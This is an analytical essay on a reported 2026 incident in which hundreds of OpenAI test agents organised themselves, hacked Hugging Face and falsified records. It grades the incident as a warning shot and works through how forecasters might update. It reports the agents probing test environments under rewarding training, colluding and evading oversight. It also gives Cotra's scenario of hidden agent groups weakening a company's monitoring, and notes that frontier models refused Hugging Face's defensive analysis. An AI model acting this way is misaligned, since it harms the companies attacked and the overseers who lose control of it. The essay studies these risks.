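Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, made nearly the opposite complaint, saying that his company's agents could already carry out this sort of attack without the latest models, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). If he is right, the break-in is weaker evidence of how far ahead OpenAI's models are, but a pause at a few leading companies also couldn't prevent similar attacks. Suiche was talking about the hacking, and he spoke before anyone outside OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents had organised themselves to do it, which surprised even some of the investigators.

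### Grading it against the eight criteria

The criteria that MIRI-aligned writers proposed for an effective warning give mixed results here. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Probably a pass | People could still shut the agents down |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody got hurt, and few people outside the industry noticed any disruption |
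| Sudden | Uncertain | OpenAI's announcement was a single moment, but similar incidents kept coming out for months |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | The scale surprised experts, but many had predicted something similar |
| Attribution | Pass | OpenAI said its own models did it |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Some people wanted AI to slow down, and others wanted more AI for defence |
| Response availability | Uncertain | Testing plans and a shutdown bill existed, but no treaty was ready |

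The episode's main strength as a warning shot was its clear attribution. OpenAI had the agents' messages, their commands and a written record of their reasoning, and it identified its own models within a day of starting to investigate. After an AI-assisted pandemic, by contrast, investigators might argue for years over whether AI was involved. The quick attribution was partly luck, since the agents wrote down what they were doing because they weren't trying to hide it from people.

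The attack almost immediately led to demand for more AI. Hugging Face's staff had wanted to use leading American models to analyse it, but the models refused because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that defenders need access to nearly the best AI within hours or even minutes of an attack. This is a sensible request from someone whose company has just been hacked, but it is also a reason to make powerful AI more widely available, while the same attack gave Soares a reason to want less of it.

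The incidents fit the "visceral" criterion least well. Three Mile Island also hurt almost nobody, but 140,000 people fled from it, while nobody had to leave home because of the Hugging Face incident. That may be why the response came mostly from AI companies and security officials, who understood what had happened without needing to feel threatened.

### Whether anyone changed their estimates

Most published estimates of the risk predate the break-in, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Carlsmith last raised his overall estimate in 2022, Christiano published his in 2023, and the two studies of worried and sceptical forecasters ended that same year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its current expert panel in April and May 2026, but it asked when AGI would arrive. The best-known AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are also about dates. Forecasters could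 move those dates by years without changing how likely they think AI is to disempower people.

The older conditional forecasts give some idea of how people might have reacted. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether developers would try to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2030. Hacking would probably count as power-seeking under the similar question in *Conditional Trees*, and OpenAI did lock the research model away afterwards, even from its own researchers. If these events come close enough to meeting the question's condition, the forecasts imply that the concerned group's median risk would rise from 20% to 30%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.20%. Both medians would rise by at least half, but the groups would remain very far apart.

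Those answers are three years old, though, and the participants may have imagined a quite different event. They were also mostly judging what the event would reveal rather than what it would cause.

How much a forecaster should update on the break-in depends on how likely it was if alignment is easy. If a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that alignment is hard, a 40% risk of disempowerment if it is hard and a 2% risk if it is easy, the total risk is 13.4%.

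| Forecaster's view of the break-in | Chance of it if alignment is hard | Chance of it if alignment is easy | New chance that alignment is hard | New total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would be surprising if alignment were easy | 80% | 40% | 46% | 19.5% |
| Almost any capable AI would do this without safeguards | 90% | 80% | 33% | 14.4% |

The numbers are invented, but the second row roughly represents the sceptics' position. Someone who thinks the test made an attack nearly inevitable has hardly any reason to change their estimate, even if they accept every detail of the investigation.

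Cotra is one of the few people to publish a detailed account of what changed her mind. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a handful of agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She was surprised by how many there were, how willingly they made sacrifices for one another and how hard they worked to falsify records. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, the break-in felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved in a dangerous direction, and did not mean that a takeover had become more than 50% likely.

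She also expects that within about six months, leading AI agents will be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. In her account, that group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while people might keep giving it more work and more chips. Taking over a company this way would still fall far short of taking over the world, and the agents would have to want to do it. But she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, since a later group might be trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

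Her change of mind deserves some weight because she read far more of the evidence than most commentators. But she was already worried about AI, and a sceptic who read the same transcripts might have noticed different things.

Soares already thought disaster was very likely, so the break-in could not raise his estimate much, but he hoped it would change other people's minds. He told the Associated Press that a lot can change once national security officials notice a serious threat. He wasn't sure this incident would be enough to get their attention, but thought the next one might be if it wasn't.

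Company leaders did change what they said in public. Altman agreed in September that AI companies need to "pace the frontier", which is hard to imagine him saying a year earlier. However, Amodei's essay also argued that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, so the break-in wasn't his only reason for wanting a slower pace. Similarly, Krueger had seen public concern growing quickly since the start of 2026, so a poll that found more concern in the autumn couldn't show how much of the increase was due to the Hugging Face break-in.

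### What one break-in can't settle

The investigation was limited to seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on beforehand, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they didn't examine the questions that matter most for disempowerment: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

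They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI has offered a partial explanation. It found that agents increasingly probed their test environments during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then rewarded them for it. This is better than the blind retraining that Yudkowsky and Soares criticize. But OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed", and nobody outside the company has checked. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether they can trace such behaviour to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

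No one can calculate how often agents behave like this. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands in this test joined the message board, but OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks, a lot of time and weaker safeguards than usual. Agents doing ordinary office work might not do this at all. On the other hand, other incidents may have gone undetected. OpenAI missed this one for weeks even though the agents crashed one of its own services.

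The break-in is evidence against the idea that AI will go straight from being too weak to frighten anyone to being too strong to stop. These agents broke into a real company, and people still caught them. They also acted when they had little chance of getting away with it for long, which a patient system planning a treacherous turn wouldn't do. But a patient system would look harmless in the same test, so catching these agents doesn't show whether other models are waiting for a better chance.

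It is just as hard to know how much of the response was due to the break-in. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, a reason unrelated to Hugging Face. Xi had warned about AI escaping human control the week before OpenAI's announcement. Some of the pauses, and perhaps the dialogue with China, might have happened anyway.
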